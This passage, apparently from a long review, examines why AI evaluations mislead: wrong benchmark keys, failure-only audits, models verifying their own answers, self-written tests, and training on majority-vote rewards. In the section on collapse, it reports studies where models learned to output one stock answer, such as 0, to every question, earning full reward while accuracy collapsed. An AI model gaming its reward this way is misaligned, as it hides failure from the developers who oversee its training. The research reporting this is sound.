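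The reply can also fail when no model has memorised anything, because a wrong key lowers the scores only of models that can solve the problem. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives an example from January 2026. The grading program for one Tier 4 problem was faulty, and when Epoch regraded the earlier answers, it found that only GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem, so the error had lowered only their scores. If the wrong keys are mostly on hard problems, they lower the best models' scores most and make the gaps between models look smaller than they are.

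The evidence from corrected benchmarks mostly supports the reply for broad rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared the rankings of 103 image classification models before and after correcting the labels on a sample of difficult images. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. *BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after removing questions with various flaws. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places, more than removing random questions did. Removing questions that showed signs of contamination did not change the ranking.

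Even if a benchmark ranks models correctly, scores that are too low for every model can mislead someone who needs to know how good a model is. OpenAI, for example, uses benchmark results to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

Wrong labels can cause a benchmark to reward worse judgement. HH-RLHF is a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to confirm 191 labelling errors in its test set. Three models trained to follow human preferences disagreed with the original labels on 73% to 83% of these items and lost points each time, so a model with worse judgement that followed the labels would have scored higher.

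However, that finding depends on which model arbitrates. When two more models from other companies judged the same pairs, all three agreed on only 38 errors. The tested models may also agree with the arbitrators partly because language models favor the same kinds of answers.

### Auditing only the failures

Reviewing every item takes a lot of work, so auditors often start with the ones that models get wrong. This finds faults efficiently, but these items aren't representative of the whole benchmark.

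Suppose an auditor of the 1,000-question benchmark checks only the 69 questions that Model A appears to fail. All 50 wrong keys are among them, so the auditor finds faults in 72% of the sample, although the rate in the whole set is 5%. A second, equally careful auditor checks only the 57 questions that Model B appears to fail, finds no wrong keys, and concludes that the benchmark is sound.

For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected problems that o3 did not solve consistently. The audit was therefore likely to find tests that reject good code, but much less likely to find tests that accept bad code, since o3 would tend to pass those and the problems would be left out of the sample. The sample also left out any problem that o3 solved consistently from memory.

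A random sample shows how much selecting items distorts the error rate. In the HH-RLHF study, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* found errors in 31.5% of the items its method flagged and in 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. Without the random sample, a reader could easily mistake 31.5% for the error rate of the whole dataset.

Correcting labels only on the questions a model failed also biases its new score, because the model can gain points but never lose any. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the corrected labels were accepted alongside the originals, but only from 64.3% to 65.3% when wrong original labels no longer earned credit. In the second case, the model gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong but lost it for 13% of those previously marked right, because those answers had matched labels for things that were not in the picture.

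## Models checking their own answers

Most questions people ask a language model come without an answer key, and the easiest verifier to use is the model that gave the answer. Self-verification, in which a model judges its own answer, looks promising because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Early tests of whether language models can exploit this difference gave mostly bad results.

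### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle. In Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same kind of problem but replaces its terms with unrelated words, such as "succumb" for an action.

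Each puzzle has an exact checker. SymPy evaluates the arithmetic, a short program compares the colours at both ends of every link, and the plan validator VAL follows the moves and tests whether they reach the goal.

In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged and criticised it in a separate query. If GPT-4 approved the answer, the system output it and stopped. Otherwise the system added the critique to the history of earlier attempts and GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, the exact checker replaced GPT-4 as the critic and either reported only that the answer was wrong or also identified the first error. In the simplest condition, GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, with no feedback, until the checker passed an answer. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

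| | Single answer | GPT-4 as critic | Exact checker, "wrong" only | Exact checker, first error named | Same prompt, up to 15 times | Same prompt, up to 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique raised the score on Blocksworld but lowered it on the other three puzzles, while the exact checker raised it on all four. Plain re-prompting kept most of the checker's gain, so that gain came mainly from giving GPT-4 more guesses and a reliable signal for when to stop. Blocksworld is a partial exception, because naming the first error raised the score to 87%, well above what 25 repetitions achieved.

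GPT-4's error rates as a verifier explain much of this. In graph colouring, it accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings (4.2%) and 25 of 382 wrong ones (6.5%), so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. On both puzzles, the system discarded correct answers and went on to worse ones.

Self-checking failed differently in Game of 24. GPT-4 accepted 79.3% of correct expressions and 10.4% of wrong ones, a respectable likelihood ratio of 7.6. But a single answer was right only 5% of the time, and the loop gave GPT-4 many chances to accept a wrong one. If a verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability 10.4% and its verdicts are independent, it has an 81% chance of accepting at least one of 15 wrong answers. GPT-4's verdicts also sometimes contradicted its own arithmetic. Given only expressions that equal 24, it evaluated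 81.6% of them to 24 but marked only 79.1% as correct.

GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans in the ordinary version of Blocksworld but 3% in the disguised one, although the two versions have the same logic and a program can check plans in either one equally easily. Even if checking is easier than solving, a short checking procedure helps only if the model carries it out, and GPT-4 evidently relied on something else.

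### Self, same-family and cross-family checks

Results from GPT-4 may not hold for later models. Lu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine benchmarks included Sudoku, matrix multiplication, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. They graded responses against the benchmark's own answers, except for puzzles with several solutions, where a program checked each response against the rules.

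Each verifier judged its own answers, answers from larger or smaller models in its family, and answers from other families. The researchers counted a base model and its further-trained version as different families. They compared the three settings by verifier gain (precision minus accuracy). To test this measure, they used 12 models in all 144 generator-verifier pairings and had the generator produce up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

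Self-verification gave the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. The pattern was strongest among the best solvers. The more accurate a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and its family, while its false acceptance rate on other families' answers fell slightly. Similarly, training in reasoning made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at verifying other families' answers, but raised their false acceptance rate on their own answers.

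Part of the difference in gain comes from how often the generator is right. Suppose a strong model has a likelihood ratio of 4 on every generator. If it is right 90% of the time, checking its own answers raises precision to 0.973, a gain of 0.073. If it checks a weaker model that is right half the time, precision rises to 0.80, a gain of 0.30. Averages over generators of different strength will therefore make a strong model look better at checking other models' answers than its own, even if it judges both equally well. This effect can't explain the rise in false acceptance, but the errors themselves could, since the few mistakes a strong model makes may be hard for any verifier to spot.

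Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from checking their answers because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, of which 100 are blind spots that it never detects, and it detects each of the others with probability 0.8. A first check, made while solving, would catch 80 of the 200 errors, or 40%. A second check would catch 16 of the remaining 120, or 13%.

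This explanation requires that the first check removes errors, which a phrase search can't show. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite earlier analyses in which most of these apparent checks had little effect on the final answer. If so, the remaining errors are not ones that a real check missed, and the small gains need another explanation.

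### The extra odds of accepting one's own error

A test of whether a model is especially prone to accept its own mistakes has to show every verifier the same wrong answers. Jin and colleagues ran such a test with six small open vision-language models and questions about medical images from five datasets. They collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had each model judge all of them, which produced 122,364 verdicts. Each verdict came from a fresh conversation that did not reveal which model had written the answer.

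The statistical analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were overall and how convincing the generators' errors were. It also allowed each verifier's leniency to vary by question. After these adjustments, all six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. The odds of acceptance ranged from 2.32 times as high for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 times as high for MedGemma-1.5-4B.

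If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 93%. A rate measured on other models' errors would therefore make a self-check look more reliable than it is.

A false acceptance does further harm when the model bases its next attempt on the verdict. Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop in which the model answered, judged itself and revised. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, while 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%.

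The reference answers in the five datasets served as ground truth. Because a correct answer can take many forms, a text-only model compared each answer with the reference. A human expert agreed with this model on 98 of 100 samples, so matching errors are unlikely to explain the result. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond medical images and models of this size. In a side comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images.

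### Four possible causes

A model might accept its own wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to see the error, or because it is lenient towards any answer. It might also be anchored on its earlier reasoning and repeat the argument instead of testing it, or prefer solutions that resemble what it would have written. These causes call for different remedies. For example, a fresh conversation could reduce anchoring, but it can't supply a missing fact.

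Models are often lenient when they check answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and then judged each of its answers. It accepted 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones, but its leniency depended on the answer. On 1,929 of the questions, the researchers also gave it wrong answers written by another model, GPT-4o. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. The prompt in this test attributed every answer to a "candidate", and Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers.

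Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model responds to how plausible an answer is and not merely to who wrote it. The drop from 31% to 11% to 2% supports the point about plausibility because all three figures come from the same questions. The comparison between 59% and 31% is harder to interpret because Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, whereas the GPT-4o answers are mostly to questions Gemma could answer.

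Missing knowledge alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a model can answer 75% of the questions and, regardless of who wrote them, accepts 20% of plausible wrong answers to those questions and 60% to the rest. It will accept 60% of its own errors, since those are all on questions it can't answer, and 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30% of wrong answers from other sources. The study therefore can't show whether plausibility matters more than authorship, or whether authorship matters at all.

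Other evidence points to missing knowledge. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on benchmarks of factual recall, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as a solver. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of supplying knowledge directly. They asked five verifiers whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it, and in some cases gave them one of the region's coordinates. The coordinate needed to answer the question raised the share of correct verdicts from 48.25% to 57.25%. With an equally accurate coordinate for the other axis, the share was 44.25%. The relevant fact helped, but the verifiers still often failed when they had it, so missing knowledge can't be their only problem.

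The verifiers in Jin and colleagues' study saw the proposed answer but not the reasoning behind it, so anchoring on that reasoning can't explain the main result. The answer itself could still have anchored them. To test this, the researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same model solve each problem again without seeing its answer. Only 125 of the new answers (8.3%) were correct, and 1,138 (75.7%) repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

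A verifier that solved the problem again and then compared the results had a false acceptance rate of 83% to 95% across the datasets, compared with 68% to 76% for one that saw the answer from the start. When a model consistently reaches the same wrong answer, solving the problem again only appears to provide an independent check. Anchoring may matter more in other settings, particularly when the model checks an answer in the same conversation that produced it.

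Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were by converting them into numerical vectors. Models with more similar solutions tended to accept more of each other's wrong answers, both within and across model families. This correlation is part of the case that models prefer familiar solutions, but it could also arise because models that write similar solutions lack the same knowledge.

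Jin and colleagues tested the preference more directly, with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, while the difference for correct answers was 10.5 points. Much of the effect is therefore a general tendency of verifiers to accept their own answers. The remaining 7.1 points are specific to errors, but they come mainly from three of the six verifiers. For the other three, this extra preference was estimated to be close to zero or negative, with wide margins of error.

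Most of these results could arise because a verifier works out its own answer and accepts whatever matches it. Such a verifier would accept its own answers whether they were right or wrong, and reject another model's correct answer when it had reached a different one. Even on a question it couldn't answer correctly, it would accept its own mistake more often than another model's. Jin and colleagues leave the cause open, and their experiments can't distinguish this mechanism from a preference for familiar wording.

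### When self-checking helps

Gemma 3 27B's rejections of its own answers were more useful than its approvals. It answered 75.5% of the trivia questions correctly, and the answers it approved were right only slightly more often, about 82% of the time. The answers it rejected were wrong about 84% of the time. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, and roughly a third of its changed answers were correct.

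Accuracy on the trivia questions rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after this second attempt, which used no outside information. GPT-4o scored the answers against the dataset's key. Its scores matched a plain text comparison for 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second ones, which were longer and more discursive. This lower agreement is a reason for some caution about the 3.7-point gain.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that the verdict depends on more than the model's original confidence in its wording. The probability Gemma had assigned to the words of a wrong answer was almost useless for predicting whether Gemma would accept it. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity just after the answer, before the instruction to verify, predicted this far better. The classifier could also predict, modestly better than chance, which corrections would succeed. The model's internal activity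 therefore contains some information about errors that its stated verdict doesn't fully convey.

Selecting the best answer from several is easier than deciding whether to accept a single one, because the verifier only has to rank the right answer above the others. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro produce 200 solutions to each problem and score each one repeatedly for correctness. The system returned the solution with the highest score, and compared the top solutions directly when their scores were close.

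| | Single answer | Most common answer of 200 | Highest-scored answer of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

The benchmark answers served only to grade the final choices, so the model made its selection without outside help. Each score comes from a single run, and on MATH the model's selections beat the most common answer by only 7 problems in 500. The gains on the other benchmarks are too large to dismiss, even if a rerun would change the exact numbers.

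One AIME problem shows how selection can succeed despite a lenient verifier. Only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The verifier gave the correct answer a score of 0.98 and the most common answer 0.36. Two other wrong answers, 6 and 0, scored 0.76 and 0.52. A rule that accepted every score above 0.5 would have passed both, but ranking by score put 601 first. Leniency does little harm to a ranking if it raises every score alike, whereas a blind spot does more harm because it can put a wrong answer at the top.

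Zhao and colleagues found that, on problems with at least one correct solution, selection improved as the pool of solutions grew, though a larger pool might be expected to confuse the verifier. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct solution written with few gaps, which is easier to verify. The model also judged better when it could compare solutions, since a disagreement between two of them suggests where an error lies. Without such aids, they found leading models remarkably weak at verification.

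Newer models still miss a good part of the improvement they could get by choosing the best of their own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave GPT-5.4-mini 86 AIME problems and had it choose among eight of its own solutions to each. The problems have whole-number answers, so grading is exact. At least one solution was right for 47 problems (54.7%), but the model chose a right one for only 36 (41.9%).

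Jain reports that self-selection recovered 36% of the available improvement. If that improvement is measured from a single attempt, a single attempt would have solved about 30 problems, and self-selection would have added about 6 of a possible 17. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Jain also reports that the stronger generator had the larger absolute gap, but two models are weak evidence of a general trend.

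### Training a model to check itself

The results described so far come from models with no special training as verifiers. Chen and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models solely to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. Each model produced solutions, and a program labelled them right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. The model earned a reward for each correct verdict. Other copies received the usual training, with rewards for correct solutions.

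The researchers tested how accurately the models judged solutions from a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Accuracy of verdicts | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to verify made all three models better at verification and about as good at solving problems as the copies trained to solve. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 21.7% for the smallest model when trained to verify and 20.2% when trained to solve. For the largest model, the figures were 38.4% and 38.9%, and the version trained to verify used only about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues argue that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in verification. Results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest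 became almost as good at verification through training to solve as through training to verify.

After training, these models judge answers without a reference, but they learned to do so from thousands of reference answers. They therefore still depend on an outside anchor during training, and they could learn any consistent error in those references. The training also excluded every problem on which all of a model's sampled solutions were wrong, because such problems gave little useful signal. Missing knowledge or a stable false belief is most likely on those problems, so this training does little to address either directly.

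### Making the check easier than the problem

Self-checking is most promising when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, 3SAT (a logic puzzle) and two sets of mathematics problems than on knowledge benchmarks. Checking a Sudoku grid means looking for repeated digits, while checking a matrix product means redoing much of the multiplication. When models checked their own answers, however, the gains were small on every kind of task.

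For some questions, a model can create a simpler check. Jin and colleagues developed MirageCheck, a procedure that rechecks an answer about an image after a model has accepted it. The model first answers the question again without access to its earlier answer, which may produce a different answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A new query containing only the image and this question produces a record of what is there. A final query matches the record to one of the two answers, without information about which came first. The acceptance stands only if the record supports the original answer.

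MirageCheck uses the rival answer only to decide what to look for, not as a vote, so the rival answer can be useful even when it is wrong. MirageCheck reduced average false acceptance to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative method. In the five-turn loop, it kept final accuracy at 41.27%, almost the same as at the start. It therefore prevented the damage from bad feedback but produced almost no improvement.

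MirageCheck also rejects more correct answers than the ordinary check does. The published averages imply that it accepts about 62% of them, compared with about 84% for the ordinary check. An acceptance from MirageCheck therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, up from roughly 1.15 for the ordinary check. For these models, acceptance by even a carefully designed self-check is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

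### An outside model is no guarantee

The obvious remedy for the own-error effect is to have a different model check the answers, which the cross-family results of Lu and colleagues support, but that model must be able to do the checking. When Jain let a stronger model from another family choose among the solutions to 86 problems, the share of correct choices rose by 3.5 percentage points (three problems) compared with self-selection. With a weaker outside model, it fell by 2.3 points (two problems). The direction of these differences is plausible, but with so few problems the evidence is slight.

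In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six small Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a programming benchmark. Asking the models to check their own answers did not improve any model's accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell by 15.5 points for Qwen3.5-4B, though the drops for some larger models were small enough to be due to chance. Kim then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a much more capable model, as an outside verifier. It accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from a Gemma model.

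At that rate, even a verifier that accepts every correct answer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.12. Its approval would raise the chance that an answer is right from 0.60 to 0.63.

The figure may be this high for several reasons. Google develops both Gemini and Gemma, so this outside verifier may have more in common with the Gemma models than its name suggests. A model that solves most of GSM8K also makes few errors, so the rate is based on a small sample. For example, accepting 17 of 19 errors would give 89.5%. Some of those errors may also be correct answers that the benchmark's key marks wrong, and the verifier would have been right to accept them.

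The outside verifier's error rate on correct answers also varied. With the same prompt, it rejected none of one model's correct GSM8K answers and 14.4% of another's.

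## Models writing their own tests and training labels

A model can also produce the reference used to check its work. Its most common answer over many attempts at a question can serve as the answer key, and it can write the tests for its own programs. In both cases the reference still comes from the model, though these methods seem more objective than asking a model for its opinion of its own answer because a program does the comparing.

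### More votes for a wrong answer

Majority voting means sampling several answers to the same question and returning the most common one. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3, and other answers that rarely repeat with probability 0.2. The wrong answer wins the vote about 85% of the time with 25 samples and about 99% of the time with 101. The right answer's chance of winning falls from 30% with one sample to about 1% with 101.

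The usual argument for voting, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that if each answer is independently correct with a probability above 0.5, the majority of a large enough sample is almost certain to be right. Here the samples are independent, but the right answer has a probability of only 0.3. It could still win the vote if no wrong answer had a probability above, say, 0.1. With enough samples, voting works if the right answer is the model's most likely answer to that question.

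A benchmark average can hide the harm. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on 70% of the questions and behaves as in the example on the rest. A single sample is right 65% of the time, and a vote over very many samples is right 70% of the time. Voting raises the average by five points but almost eliminates right answers to the other 30% of questions.

### Errors that every sample repeats

When votes split between 50% and 30%, the user can see that something may be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* studied errors that give no such warning. The researchers first recorded the answer a model gives when sampling is switched off, then drew 15 random samples. They counted an error as self-consistent if the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing. This definition is strict, because a wrong answer needs a probability of about 0.955 per sample to have an even chance of appearing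 in all 15.

They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a large model's mistakes.

The researchers then tested several error detectors. The table gives results for Llama3.1-8B on the science questions. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

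| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model asked whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The disagreement detector fails almost by definition, since these errors produce no disagreement while some correct answers vary a little between samples. The classifier's drop from 0.91 to 0.73 is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. It suggests that these errors are hard to distinguish from correct answers even using the model's internal activity.

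The researchers had a second model read the first model's answer and trained another classifier on the second model's internal activity. This helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters improved detection somewhat. However, both classifiers learned from answers already labelled right or wrong, so the method also relies on an outside answer key.

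Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated how well any detector could do using only the agreement among a model's own samples. They trained a neural network to make the best use of that information and found that existing methods performed nearly as well. Comparing the samples with a second model's answers raised the estimated limit, even when the second model was weaker.

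To save money, their final system consults the second model only when the first model's samples agree moderately. It accepts highly consistent answers without a second check, so it would miss self-consistent errors, which are the kind the second model is most needed to catch.

### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from an answer key. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model instead wrote 64 answers to each question, and the most common one became the label. Answers that matched the label earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. The updated model then generated new answers to set the labels again, so the labels could change during training.

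Training on the test questions, without the correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some models even ended up more accurate than their original majority vote. A likely reason is that training on questions where the right answer is already the most common also improves the model's reasoning on other questions, where the right answer can then overtake a wrong one. Without that improvement, the reward entrenches whichever answer is ahead. In the earlier example, suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer.

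| Rounds of training | Leading wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.018 |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

Zuo and colleagues partly attribute the gains on hard questions to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the label and correctly earned 0, even when the label was also wrong.

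Even with this 92% accuracy, whenever the label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is also wrong, so the precision of acceptance on that question is zero. The accuracy also depends on the errors being scattered across different answers. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, if the wrong answer won the vote, only 20% of the answers would receive the correct reward.

### Collapse into a single answer

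*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but with larger sets of training problems and separate test problems. With two of the training sets, the model's best accuracy about matched that of a copy trained with real answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose just as quickly, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the copy trained with real answers kept improving.

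The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to end its responses with nearly the same final answer whatever the question. Because its responses agreed, they all earned the full reward. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of responses that earned the full reward, both from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula but again answered 0.

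The model's other abilities may survive such a collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained on majority votes in mathematics did about as well on programming and general knowledge after collapsing as before. But the damage can go further. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote essentially random text before its stock answer.

### When training on votes stays stable

Training on votes seems safer with a small, fixed set of questions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it did not collapse. They suggest that it quickly settled on one answer to each problem and then had nothing more to learn. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, so when all the answers agree, none is above average and the model stops changing. With a large set, the model keeps meeting questions on which its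 answers disagree, and a simple way for it to remove the disagreement is to give the same answer to every question. This may be why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, reported mostly gains.

Easier questions also help, because the right answer is more likely to get the most votes. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model avoided collapse through three passes over the data. This worked even when they chose the questions by how strongly the model's answers agreed, without using the real answers. Similarly, Zuo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest.

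Another remedy is to take all the votes before training starts and keep those labels fixed. Some labels will be wrong and stay wrong, but the model can no longer earn a reward by changing its answers and its labels together. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, fixed labels kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. A small set of real answers can also reveal a collapse that doesn't show up in the reward. The researchers used the real answers for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and could stop training before the collapse by monitoring accuracy on those problems.

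Newer methods try to intervene earlier. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the leader changes. These signals can show that an answer is becoming entrenched, but not whether it is correct, since a right or wrong answer can hold 97% of the votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that such safeguards reduce the bias but still take the reward from the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a tool to check answers, which can overturn a popular wrong one. The check adds new evidence if the model gives the tool the right problem.

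### One misreading in both program and tests

Programs seem to avoid this circularity because a computer can run them. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes every number that occurs more than once in a list. The model thinks the function should remove the extra copies and keep one of each. It writes the program and then three tests.

| Input | What the user wants | What the program returns | What the test expects |
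|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 4, 9 | 7, 9 | 4, 7, 9 | 4, 7, 9 |
| 5, 5, 8 | 8 | 5, 8 | 5, 8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The program passes all three tests, while a correct program would fail two of them. Running the program gives reliable evidence that it returns 4, 7, 9 for the first input. But the expected output came from the same misreading as the code, and running the program can't correct that misreading.

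Such tests can still find places where the program departs from the model's interpretation of the task, but they can't reveal that the interpretation is wrong. For example, if the program crashed on an empty list, a test with that input would reveal the crash.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things built from one interpretation fail on the same inputs. Having a separate agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading, for example from the first agent's code. Even then, two agents running on the same model might misread the request in the same way. One of the paper's empirical questions is whether separating the agents is enough or whether they also need different models.

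### How often generated tests are wrong

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models write wrong tests. Given each problem's description, four models from 2024 each wrote a program and ten tests. The researchers then compared the tests' expected outputs with the outputs of the benchmark's reference programs. They also had the models repair their programs twice, using details of failures on either the models' own tests or trusted ones. The table gives percentages for HumanEval, a set of 164 basic Python problems.

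| | Expected outputs correct | Suites with no wrong output | First program correct | After repair with trusted tests | After repair with own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 89.1 | 56.7 | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.7 | 49.4 | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.9 | 44.5 | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 |

Between 10% and 15% of the expected outputs were wrong, and between 41% and 56% of the test suites contained at least one wrong output. Of GPT-4o's ten-test suites, 59% had no wrong outputs, but only about 34% would have had none if its errors had been spread at random. Its errors must therefore cluster on certain problems, as we would expect if a model misreads a problem and then gets several of its tests wrong.

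Every model did better after repairing its programs with trusted tests and worse after repairing them with tests it had written itself. Most of the harm came from false rejections, where the tests failed a correct program. GPT-4o's first program was correct on 87.8% of problems, but only 59.2% of its test suites had no wrong expected outputs, so on at least 29% of problems a correct program was checked against a faulty suite. About 12% of its first programs were wrong. If a correct program fails whenever an expected output is wrong, then at least 70% of the failures were false rejections.

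Telling a model what the failed test expected made this worse, because the model could change a correct program to produce the wrong output. Claude-3.5-Sonnet fell to 79.3% when it saw these details and to 86.6% when it was told only that its program had failed.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, the models' first programs were wrong more often, so a failed test was more likely to indicate a real bug. One round of repair based only on whether the program had failed raised GPT-4o's score from 46.0% to 49.3%. The other three models' scores fell slightly.

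Chen and colleagues also showed each model how the values in its program changed step by step on a test input, without giving it the expected output or saying whether the program had passed. After two rounds, GPT-4o improved from 76.5% to 79.1% on MBPP, another set of basic problems, and from 46.0% to 47.6% on LiveCodeBench. Llama-3-70B got slightly worse on MBPP, but this method avoided most of the harm from wrong expected outputs. The model still had to judge the steps by its own reading of the problem, so it could miss the mistake in the list example.

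### Tests that copy the code

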